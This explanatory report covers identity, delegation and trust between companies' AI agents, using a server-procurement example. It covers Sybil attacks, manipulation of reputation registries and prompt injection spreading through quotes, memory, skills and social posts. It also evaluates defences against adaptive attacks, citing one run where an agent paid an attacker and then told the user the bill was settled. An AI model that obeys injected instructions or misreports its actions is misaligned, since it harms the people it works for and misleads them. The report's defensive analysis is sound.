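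session permissions = B's policy ∩ (A's maximum ∩ B's maximum)

The symbol ∩ means "only what both sets contain". Here A makes the request and B responds, and B's policy can remove permissions but never add any. If an engineer at the company accidentally writes a policy that allows every tool, the buying agent still can't exceed the maximum on its card. In a system that relies on the policy alone, the same mistake would let the agent use every tool. An agent can also create a child agent with a smaller set of permissions and a card that expires no later than its own. Revoking the parent's card revokes the cards of all its descendants.

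The formula is less suitable for agents with different jobs. A company may want to use a supplier's agent because it can look up the supplier's stock, which the buying agent has no permission to do. If the two cards describe permissions in the same terms, the intersection removes the stock lookup. Delegation has a similar restriction, since a child card always belongs to the same organisation as its parent. The buying agent could pass authority to its own sub-agent but not issue a child card to a supplier's agent.

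Zou and colleagues report no experiments. They call the work a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed measurements and attacks by testers to later publications. They compare InterSAGE with other designs on thirteen criteria they chose themselves, and only InterSAGE covers them all. Their security argument assumes that the registry is honest and that nobody has broken into the kernel. The first assumption matters a great deal because the registry checks several kinds of evidence but, under the paper's formula for the card, puts a single signature on the result. An attacker with the registry's key could therefore invent the developer, the code and the operator together.

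The exchange between the two kernels, as the paper describes it, also has two faults. In a standard exchange, each side signs a random number that the other has just chosen, which shows that the signature is new. In InterSAGE, each side signs a number of its own. Someone who had recorded a supplier's signed number could therefore send it to the buyer and pass for the supplier at this step, unless the buyer could recognise the number as old. The numbers are supposed to expire after 60 seconds, but the signature does not cover the time. The two sides then compute a shared secret from the numbers and signatures they sent each other, so an eavesdropper could compute it too. An encrypted connection would keep the eavesdropper out, and a full specification could correct both faults, but the paper claims that the protocol already withstands an attacker who can intercept and replay any message.

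Two agents that meet directly need at least two queries to the registry. Saving copies of cards would make this faster, but a saved card can be out of date, just as the buying agent's limit was. Zou and colleagues therefore want the registry to send revocation notices. They also say the design does not cover an agent that follows an injected instruction within its permissions. If the sub-agent is authorized to buy $3,000 of drives and instructions on a malicious web page lead it to order the wrong ones, InterSAGE would let the order through.

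### Standards in late 2026

Most of the technical parts are established standards, but the rules for combining them in agents are still drafts or proposals.

| Body | Adopted | Draft, proposal or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards institute | No agent-specific standard among the work described here | Concept paper and a planned demonstration project |
| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect (2014), for logging people in | A community group's recommendations; OIDC-A, a proposed extension for agents |
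| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | OAuth 2.0 (2012), for granting limited access; token exchange (2020), for swapping one token for another | HDP, a draft for tracing an agent's authority to a human; discussions in several groups |

In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft that asks for advice on a demonstration project. Its questions include how AI agents differ from other software agents, which suggests that the work is at an early stage. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a NIST talk in November. The project has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and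 authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST intends to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect instead of inventing a new framework.

That approach saves work, but the existing standards were developed for people logging in to websites. With OAuth, a person usually allows an application to use an account. When one company's agent deals with another's, there may be no person present on either side, and each agent has to verify the other.

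The IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed some of these problems at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. Flanagan describes a joint session of its OAuth group and its workload identity group, which deals with credentials for running programs. The groups discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This matters when the buying agent starts a sub-agent, because the supplier may need to block the sub-agent without blocking every copy of the program. The meeting also included a "birds of a feather" session on tracing delegation between agents. The IETF uses such sessions to explore a subject before deciding whether to set up a working group, so a standard is probably not coming soon.

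The World Wide Web Consortium has standardized decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials, adopting version 2.0 of its credentials model in May 2025. A company can therefore build a standard credential for its buying agent today, but an outside operator's agent doesn't have to accept it.

### The missing issuer

The largest gap is institutional. Reid and colleagues find mature standards for identifiers and credentials but no widely trusted issuer to make agents' credentials meaningful. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no comparable issuer.

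Reid and colleagues compare the situation with the web before Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that made certificates for encrypted connections nearly universal by issuing them to websites automatically and for free. They see nobody with the standing or the money to do the same for agents. They suggest a government-funded standards body, though none has taken on the task.

The comparison is useful but covers only part of the problem. Let's Encrypt can work automatically because it only checks whether the applicant controls a web address. A fraudulent shop can pass that test for its own address. An equivalent service for agents could cheaply confirm that a key belongs to a particular address, which would help identify the agent. Establishing who answers for the agent takes company records or identity documents, and sometimes a person to examine them. This costs more and gives whoever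 does the checking power over who can take part.

Authority to spend does not require a global issuer. The company is the natural issuer of its own buying agent's token, because only the company can decide how much the agent may spend. A supplier only needs to know that the signing key belongs to the company. For a well-known firm, a key published at its usual web address may be enough. The lack of a global issuer matters most for small firms and private individuals the other side has never heard of.

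Agent credentials are in commercial use where a trusted issuer already exists. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. Customers of two banks can authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the shop and the banks can each recognise that an agent made the payment. This is a closed federation, in which the banks already know their customers and a card network sets the rules. The OpenID Foundation's group expects that in an open federation, large organisations will run their own sources of trust and smaller ones will rely on a service. It points to OpenID Federation, a framework in which trusted bodies vouch for issuers through signed records. A company's software can follow the chain of records from an unfamiliar issuer to a body the company already accepts. The company still has to choose which bodies to accept at the top of the chain.

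Revocation is also harder without a central issuer. There may be no list of everyone who might later check an agent's credential, so there is no reliable way to tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly. Reid and colleagues note that this works poorly for long-running agents, which need constant renewals. If the issuer goes offline for longer than a credential lasts, an honest agent can lose its proof of identity in the middle of a deal.

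## What stops one operator from appearing as many?

An agent's credentials do not show how many other agents its operator runs. Running many agents is normal. A large supplier might use one selling agent for servers and another for cables, and tell its customers that both belong to it. According to an estimate that circulated in early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human principals, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Running many agents becomes a Sybil attack only when the operator presents them as independent, as in the earlier example of three quotes from a single seller.

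### Douceur's argument

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a participant cannot reliably tell whether unfamiliar identities belong to different parties unless a central authority vouches for them. In the paper's model, participants know one another only through messages. The other conditions favor the defender, because every message arrives within a fixed time and nobody can flood the network or break the encryption. An attack that works under these conditions will also work on the real internet.

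Without an authority to consult, a buyer can learn about a new seller only from its own tests or from other participants.

The only useful test is a task that one party could not do alone. For example, the company could send every seller a different hard puzzle and give them all one minute to solve it by computer. But a seller with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest seller the company wants to admit can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand sellers. If the company tests sellers on different days, one ordinary computer can pass every test in turn. Douceur also considered requiring each identity to store a large file and checking it from time to time. This test can run indefinitely, but it fills most of an honest participant's storage.

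Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If the company accepts any seller that three accepted sellers vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with only enough computing power for one identity can get several accepted if members test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest members, the attacker can show one name to three of them on Monday, a second name to another three on Tuesday, and so on. By Thursday it has four names, each with three honest members to vouch for it.

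Douceur concludes that tests and vouching work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. Equal resources are particularly implausible when one agent runs on a home computer and another in a data centre.

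Douceur's idea of an authority is broad, however. It includes the organisations that allocate internet addresses, when a system identifies members by address, and the hardware manufacturer, when a system uses keys built into devices. Designers may not notice that they rely on such an authority until it fails them. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identified machines partly by internet address. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses threatened to undermine the system.

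The argument shows that an open system without an authority cannot reliably count its members, but many safeguards work without a count. For example, a third party that holds the company's payment until the servers arrive protects the company equally well whether the seller has one account or a thousand.

### A sound auction that false names break

A rule that works well among known members can fail once identities are free. Suppose the company sells two used servers, A and B, in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. Bidders state what each server, and the pair, is worth to them. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays for the loss that its presence causes the other bidders:

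payment = (most the others could get without this bidder) − (what the others get now)

If each bidder has only one identity and acts alone, nobody can do better than to bid honestly. A bid helps decide what the bidder wins, but the price the bidder pays depends only on the other bids.

Bidder 1 values each server at 6 and the pair at 12, in hundreds of dollars. Bidder 2 wants only the pair, which it values at 8. Since 12 is more than 8, bidder 1 wins both servers. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have won the pair, worth 8 to it. Now it gets nothing, so bidder 1 pays the difference, which is 8.

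Now bidder 1 poses as two bidders, one who offers 6 for server A and one who offers 6 for server B. Together they still outbid bidder 2. Without the first false bidder, the best allocation would give bidder 2 the pair, worth 8. With the first false bidder, the others get 6, the value of server B to the second false bidder. The first therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2. The second pays 2 by the same reasoning, so bidder 1 pays 4 in all and the company loses half its revenue.

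The trick can do more harm than this. If each false bidder offers 8, each pays nothing, because the other bidders get 8 with or without it. Someone who values each server at only 3 could therefore get the pair for free, even though bidder 2 values it more.

Yokoo and colleagues analysed this problem in the early 2000s and called it false-name bidding. They also proved that no auction of this kind can both make false names useless and always give the items to those who value them most. A company that doesn't know who its bidders are therefore has to give up one of these properties, for example by selling each server separately, which would not suit bidder 2. Majority votes are also vulnerable, since one party may be able to cast several votes.

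### Why honest newcomers bear the cost

An operator can also use its identities one after another, dropping each name once it has a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this in a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, while the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

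If names are permanent, a simple rule can keep everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they cheat anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point at once but loses 2 in the next round, getting −1 instead of 1. On average, then, cheating gains nothing for a player who has at least an even chance of still being in the game next round.

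When names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can restore cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that veterans treat them badly at first. Newcomers accept this because better treatment follows, and a cheat who changes names has to go through it again. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable set of strategies achieves substantially more cooperation than this. Without malice or mistakes, players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but a single typing error would then end cooperation for the whole community.

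The server company imposes dues on new sellers if it gives them only small orders and pays them late. Honest new sellers then lose business because of what others have done, and the company may miss good offers.

Dues are easier to set in the game than in procurement because every round of the game has the same stakes. A real seller could accept poor terms on small orders and then recover the loss many times over by cheating on a large one, so the company also has to limit how much a seller with a good record can take at once. The game also assumes that the public history is true. Friedman and Resnick deliberately leave aside the reliability of players' reports about one another, but a real reputation system depends on those reports.

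### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and anyone can use it to register an agent or review one. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent's services. Its reputation registry stores reviews, each with a numerical score and labels for what the score measures, such as uptime. A third registry would record independent checks of agents' work.

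Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working copy of the registry for independent checks on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
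| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews except flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract calls the services in the second row live, but the researchers counted services declared in a file, and some may not respond. More than half of Ethereum's registrations had no pointer to a file. The same description of a trading agent appeared on 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Empty and copied registrations are not necessarily fraudulent, since people may reserve an identity before they build the agent, and platforms register agents for their customers. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of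 them to separate addresses.

The reputation registry prevents owners from reviewing their own agents, but only from accounts that the registry links to the agent. An owner can get round this by opening another account. The registry's summary function then averages the scores and accepts almost any number as a score. To move an average from m to a target t when an agent has n reviews, an attacker submits one score of

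(n + 1)t − nm

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but most agents have so few reviews that one extra perfect score is enough to lift the median agent's score above 90. Using the median score instead of the average would help only a little, because an attacker could still control the result by supplying more than half of the reviews. At Base's median fee, outnumbering 1,552 honest reviews would cost about $4. A better formula therefore can't protect a reputation system in which anyone can create reviewers for almost nothing.

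Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with the payments agents received. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments received $0.70, 259 times the cost of manipulating a score. Both sums are tiny, and the study does not establish that anyone lost money because of a false score.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's scores and assumes that users will choose whose reviews to count. The server company could defeat the cheap attack by counting only reviews from firms it knows. But this requires a list of trusted reviewers, and the services envisioned in the specification for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

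### How reliable are the Sybil figures?

To find Sybils, the researchers traced which account first sent each reviewer the currency it needed for fees. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including across blockchains.

This method can flag innocent reviewers, because an exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may fund its users' first transactions. The researchers exclude funding by smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but this doesn't exclude payments from an exchange that uses an ordinary account. They do not give an error rate.

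The method can also miss attackers who fund each account separately or through a contract. In a further check of contract-funded accounts, the researchers found 80 on Base that led back to one operator. Each had given perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction.

The reviewers' behaviour supports many of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote about three-quarters of all reviews, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. But that chain had only 76 reviewers, so its 59.2% figure represents 45 accounts and could change a lot if the method misjudged one large group.

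The percentages are therefore uncertain, but there is reason not to rely on raw scores even without them. Anyone can fabricate a score for a few cents, and at least 98.7% of the reviews on each chain offered no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry does not check claims of payment, so they add little. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of reviews that claimed a payment, the same share as for reviews with no evidence.

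### Making identities scarce

The available remedies make extra identities either harder to obtain or useless. At least one is mandatory in an open federation where the company pays strangers based on three supposedly independent quotes, unless another safeguard limits the loss.

| Remedy | How it limits false identities | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agents to a principal | All of a principal's agents count as one | One owner can control several companies |
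| Proof of personhood | Each person gets one identity | People can sell or lend their identities |
| Entry fee | Each identity costs money | It also deters small honest participants |
| Deposit | Each identity puts money at risk | It depends on detecting cheating |
| Trust-graph limit | New identities add no new trust | Someone must choose whom to trust first |
| Independent validation | The check covers the work, not the number of reviewers | Many outcomes are hard to check |

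Binding agents to a principal lets the company count principals instead of keys. Xiong and colleagues recommend this for reviews, with a cap on each principal's influence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain, so that an operator cannot escape a bad record by replacing the code. They would also keep a separate reputation for each subject, since a seller with a good record on cables may still be unreliable on servers. Their evidence so far is simulations of the reputation system and a prototype that measures the overhead of verification.

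Someone still has to verify the principal, and company records may not be enough. A seller with three shell companies can submit three quotes from three genuine principals. Detecting this would require finding out who owns each shell company, which costs money and reveals information that honest owners may want to keep private.

Proof of personhood aims to give each person one identity without necessarily revealing their name. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person receives one online persona. Parties in different cities should take place at the same time so that nobody can travel from one to the next. Douceur found the same problem with puzzles set on different days.

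Friedman and Resnick suggest a certificate that an issuer grants only once to each person in a given setting, such as a group of related forums. The certificate has no visible link to the person's real name. Someone who cheats cannot return under a new name, so other participants have less reason to distrust newcomers. However, the issuer must be trustworthy, and an attacker can buy certificates from people who don't use them. These schemes also suit people better than businesses, because a supplier with 500 employees could get 500 votes on the quality of its own servers.

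An entry fee makes each identity cost money, but it has to be high to deter a valuable attack. Suppose a seller uses three accounts to overcharge the company by $3,000 on one order. A fee of $1,000 per account would cancel the gain. If the seller can repeat the trick on ten orders, the fee has to be $10,000 per account. A small firm that expects to earn $200 a year from selling cables would not pay either amount. Fees let participants trust newcomers from the start, but their main drawback, according to Friedman and Resnick, is that they keep out people who have little to gain from joining.

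### How large must a deposit be?

A deposit is less of a burden on honest participants, who get it back when they leave. Someone who is caught cheating loses it. Let G be the gain that a cheat keeps, p the chance of detection and D the deposit. Cheating brings in G and costs D with probability p, so on average it is worth

G − pD

Honest dealing earns no such gain and loses no deposit. Cheating therefore has no advantage on average when G − pD is zero or less, which gives the condition

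pD ≥ G

If a seller can gain $500 by cheating and has a 25% chance of being caught, the deposit must be at least $500 ÷ 0.25 = $2,000. At $2,000 the seller breaks even on average by cheating, so a careful designer would ask for more. This calculation applies if the seller keeps the $500 even when caught. If the company can recover the money, the minimum falls to $1,500.

The formula fails when one deposit backs several deals at once. A seller who cheats ten buyers on the same day gains $5,000, and if the chance of detection is still 25%, the deposit has to be $20,000. The formula also fails if the seller can withdraw the deposit before anyone discovers the fraud, so the company must hold the money at least until the servers have arrived and its engineers have tested them.

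The chance of detecting a fraud is hard to estimate because successful frauds may leave no record. If it is actually 5% instead of 25%, the required deposit rises from $2,000 to $10,000.

Honest sellers may also lose their deposits by mistake. If this happens with probability f, an honest seller loses fD per deal on average, and the condition becomes (p − f)D ≥ G. If f is 5%, the deposit in the example rises to $2,500, and an honest seller loses an average of $125 per deal. No deposit is large enough if honest sellers lose theirs as often as cheats do, so the choice of who judges disputes matters as much as the size of the deposit.

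The deposit won't deter some attackers. A rival may be willing to lose $2,000 to delay the company's new data centre by a month. An attacker who has hijacked an honest supplier's agent risks only the supplier's money. Because the formula uses the cheat's gain instead of the victim's loss, a deposit that deters most cheats may also be too small to compensate the company.

### Limiting losses with a trust graph

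*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money can flow to strangers, however many identities they have. It represents trust as links between participants, each with a capacity equal to the amount of money one participant is prepared to risk on the other. A buyer can pay a seller only if one or more chains of links from the buyer to the seller have enough spare capacity for the payment.

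The seller receives the payment at once, and the system reserves that amount of capacity on every link in the chain. If the buyer reports that the goods were satisfactory, the system releases the reservation and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, with capacity equal to the payment. If the buyer complains, the system permanently removes the reserved capacity. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the system releases the capacity but adds no new trust.

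Suppose honest participants have only two links, each with a capacity of $10,000, to accounts a fraudster controls. The fraudster can create ten thousand more accounts and give them unlimited trust in one another. Every payment from an honest buyer to any of the fraudster's accounts still has to cross one of the two links, so honest buyers can have at most $20,000 at risk.

A new seller needs a first link, which it can buy by paying a non-refundable fee to a "trust root", a participant that the system assumes to be honest. The link's capacity equals the fee, so a seller that pays $500 can receive up to $500 in purchases at a time until it earns more trust. The system therefore combines an entry fee with a period of dues.

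In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. The tests ran on a local blockchain, using artificial workloads and a network built from real Ethereum transactions. They do not show how people in a live market would assign trust.

AgentValve limits fraud but doesn't make it unprofitable. A seller that pays $500 to join and then honestly fills $5,000 worth of orders could have $5,500 of capacity, take up to that amount in new payments, and disappear. The limit is still useful, because with the same record in an ordinary reputation system, the seller might have persuaded the company to pay $50,000.

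A malicious buyer can also destroy capacity between honest participants by buying from honest sellers and then complaining. AgentValve limits this harm by restricting the length of the chains. If chains have at most five links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest participants can destroy at most $4 of capacity between them.

Douceur's argument still applies to this design. Someone has to choose the trust roots, and a dishonest one can extend trust to any number of false sellers. The system replaces an authority that checks every participant with a small group that decides where trust begins. This takes less work, but participants in an open federation still have to agree on the group.

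### Checking the work instead of the seller

Independent validation checks what the seller delivers, so buyers rely less on reputation. The unused ERC-8004 registry would accept several kinds of evidence. Validators who have posted deposits could repeat a computation, a cryptographic proof could show that a program ran correctly, or protected hardware could attest to the code that ran.

These methods suit a seller of computing services, but none of them can show that forty servers reached a data centre. To confirm that, the company needs a carrier's delivery record or an inspection by its own staff. It also has to choose the validators carefully, because if any three can approve a delivery, a dishonest seller can create all three.

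The company may not need to count sellers either. It asks for three quotes to avoid overpaying, but it could instead calculate a benchmark from its own purchase records and published prices, and refuse any quote more than 10% above it. An operator posing as three sellers could then raise the price no further than a single seller could.

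## How can an agent use a stranger's message without obeying it?

A valid credential does not make a message safe to read. One of the company's twelve suppliers could send a correctly signed quote containing an instruction for the buying agent to forward every rival quote. The agent has to read the quote to learn the price, and it may then follow the instruction.

### Why language models confuse data with instructions

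Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them as part of a query. Developers fixed this by setting the query's structure first and inserting the user's text afterwards, so the text could no longer act as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this fix relies on the formal grammar of a query language, which ordinary language lacks. A model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's quote as one stream of text, and its training encourages it to follow instructions wherever they appear. According to research Narisetty and colleagues cite, neither prompting nor further training reliably makes current models keep the two apart.

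Ignoring every outside instruction would not work either. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes a service that asks for a code it has sent to the user's inbox. A supplier's quote may likewise ask the buyer to reply with the quote number. The buying agent should follow that request but not the one about rival quotes, even though both may be politely worded and appear in the same document.

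### How an injection spreads

An injection can spread between agents because one agent's output is often another's input. Suppose a selling agent reads a hostile web page and copies a sentence from it into a quote. The buying agent receives the sentence from a known supplier and may pass it to the budget checker, which receives it from an agent in its own organization. The sentence seems more trustworthy at each step, although nobody has checked it.

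Memory can carry an injection from one task to another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information long after the original source is gone. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory, with a success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures only whether the entries were planted, and they do harm only if the agent later acts on them.

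Shared tools can also carry hostile instructions. Many agents load "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of job. In the format that *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) analyses, the description of every installed skill enters the model's instructions before the user asks for anything. A hostile description can therefore influence an agent that never uses the skill. The paper cites a study of 42,447 skills in which injection patterns were the most common type of vulnerability.

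Public posts can reach many agents at once. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam, examines 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from about 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found that 506 posts (2.6%) had embedded instructions for the agents reading them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all copies of the same request to upvote the post and follow certain accounts.

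The report's abstract calls the 506 posts "attacks", but its list of findings calls them "attempts", which is more accurate because Riegler and Gautam counted posts and did not measure how many agents obeyed them. They still conclude that manipulation between agents is effective, partly because a single account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands, but that count only shows how active the account was. Agents also may not have come up with the attempts themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of Moltbook, describes people who got past the platform's check for agents and ran injection campaigns.

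### What an ordinary member can do

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a message from a legitimate member leads to actual harm. The attacker runs one agent with genuine credentials and changes only what that agent's role normally lets it publish or send. The attacker steals nothing, breaks no encryption and has no accomplices.

The researchers built 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal, agents, tools and starting records, and differ only in one thing the attacker controls. In a finance task, for example, one agent checks whether a batch of payments has approval, and another then holds the batch or prepares it for submission. The attacker rewrites the description of its own service so that the first agent will choose that service to answer the question.

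If the first agent chooses the attacker's service, the attack has succeeded locally. The second agent may then trust the false answer and prepare the payments, which counts as harm. It may instead check the official records and hold the batch, so the local success does not affect the task.

Liu and colleagues ran every pair with three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra), for a total of 5,850 runs. All the agents used the OpenClaw framework. A third of the pairs used A2A, a third used the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and a third used the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). ANP lets agents in different organisations find and authenticate each other without a central service, while BCS routes all messages through one. The ranges below span the three models' averages.

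| Protocol | Attacks that succeeded locally | Local successes that led to harm |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |

The averages hide large differences between types of attack. In the type closest to prompt injection, an agent gives received content too much authority, for instance by treating a remark as an approval. With GLM-5.2, these attacks succeeded locally 99.9% of the time on A2A and 97.3% on ANP. But 91.7% of the local successes on A2A led to harm, compared with 7.1% on ANP. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly 92% of attacks did harm on A2A and 7% on ANP. Testing only the first agent would have made the two protocols look about equally dangerous.

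Attacks on routing, which send a message or task to the wrong agent, had the opposite pattern on BCS. They succeeded locally only 48.3–66.7% of the time, but every local success led to harm.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP did well on content because it verifies the sender without giving the message any authority, so later agents ask for evidence. This doesn't fully explain the result, since A2A's signatures don't give a message any authority either.

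The harm was also simulated, and the same model ran the agents and judged unclear outcomes, so the agents and the judge could share errors. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which created BCS. The results are good evidence that local success is a poor measure of harm, but weaker evidence for ranking the protocols.

The researchers also gave a model the records of harmful runs and asked it to name the agent responsible. On a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations, the model scored 29.7% with only the protocols' own logs and 95.5% when it also had records linking each message to the agent that used it and to the outcome.

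### One hostile quote and six defences

Suppose a supplier's agent sends the company a quote for forty servers. The quote contains an instruction for the buying agent to forward rival suppliers' quotes, payment details that list an attacker's bank account, and a false delivery date.

**Filters and paraphrasing.** A filter is usually a small model that scores each sentence of a message and removes any that look like an injection. In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the message, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording but may preserve the attack's meaning. Either method might remove the sentence about rival quotes but would probably leave the bank account in, because invoices are supposed to contain one. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes a related point about injections on the same subject as the user's task, which filters have to tell apart from legitimate content.

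The company can use a **fixed message schema**, accepting quotes only as a form with fields for the part number, quantity, price, delivery date and bank account. A price field that accepts only numbers would reject the sentence about rival quotes, but an "additional comments" box would let it back in. The form would still accept the false date and the attacker's account, because both fit their fields.

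The company can also divide the work between two models. In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "get the price from each quote, choose the lowest, draft an order". A reading model, which has no tools, then extracts the price from each quote. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the design, explains that an injection that reaches the reading model cannot send instructions back to the planner and can only change the value the reader returns. The sentence about rival quotes therefore cannot add a step that forwards them, but it could make the reader return the wrong price.

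CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may see it, and ordinary software checks these labels before any tool runs. The company could require that bank accounts come from its own supplier register, so the software would refuse to pay an account taken from the quote. The company could also forbid sending data from one supplier's quote to another supplier. The software would still accept the delivery date from the quote, because the supplier is the proper source for it.

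This rule about bank accounts works well for the twelve suppliers, whose accounts the company put on file when they signed their contracts. A stranger has no account on file, so the company must get the account details from the stranger or from someone who vouches for the account. The company therefore needs another protection for the first payment, such as a low cap or a third party that holds the money.

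**Permission checks can run outside the model.** The payment system that enforces the spending limit can also reject payments to any account not on an approved list. Similar checks can restrict where the agent sends messages, but a list of allowed channels is not enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, an injection can make it leak data in a plausible email. The buying agent has to write to suppliers, so the check must consider a message's content as well as its destination.

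If the company uses an outside tool to convert quotes into its own format, it can require one that the publisher has signed. This prevents an attacker from secretly altering or replacing the tool, but it doesn't make a hostile quote safe, because an unaltered tool will still carry the quote's contents into the new format.

| Defence | Request for rival quotes | Attacker's bank account | False delivery date |
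|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or paraphrase | Often stopped | Usually passes | Passes |
| Fixed schema | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| Reader with no tools | Cannot add an action | Passes | Passes |
| Origin labels | Stopped | Stopped if the account must come from the register | Passes |
| Permission checks | Stopped if they cover content | Stopped if the account must be on a list | Passes |
| Signed tool | Passes | Passes | Passes |

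The false date gets through everything because it is a lie and not an instruction, and lies need different safeguards.

Signing matters more when the tool itself is hostile. Fortune (2026) reported that someone had uploaded 14 fake skills to ClawHub, a public skill directory, within days. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected users' computers. Still, a signature would not have made them safe, since criminals can sign their own software. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who direct users to a list of vetted tools and test anything else in isolation before it gets access to real data. Even a legitimate tool that passes vetting may later fetch a page that contains an injection.

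### Tests against attackers who adapt

Researchers have often tested defences against a fixed list of injections. This favours the defence, because a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. Narisetty and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences that operate on the model or its input. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

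*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates a kind of adaptive attack that needs fewer resources. The attack runs without information about which defence is in place, and its only feedback is how often each attempt works. A language model uses that feedback to rewrite the injection up to six times. The researchers tested ten defences with five models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks.

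Filters were much weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of adaptive ones succeed. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. In one case, the attacker rewrote an obvious command as an ordinary-looking notice of new payment details on a bill. PIGuard passed the whole bill, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

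PIGuard also removed a lot of harmless text. With the much stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, it reduced the agent's completion rate on attack-free tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, and 8.2% of adaptive attacks still succeeded.

Vague requests were the most dangerous. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense because an agent told to follow a supplier's onboarding document has no independent way to recognise a step that doesn't belong there.

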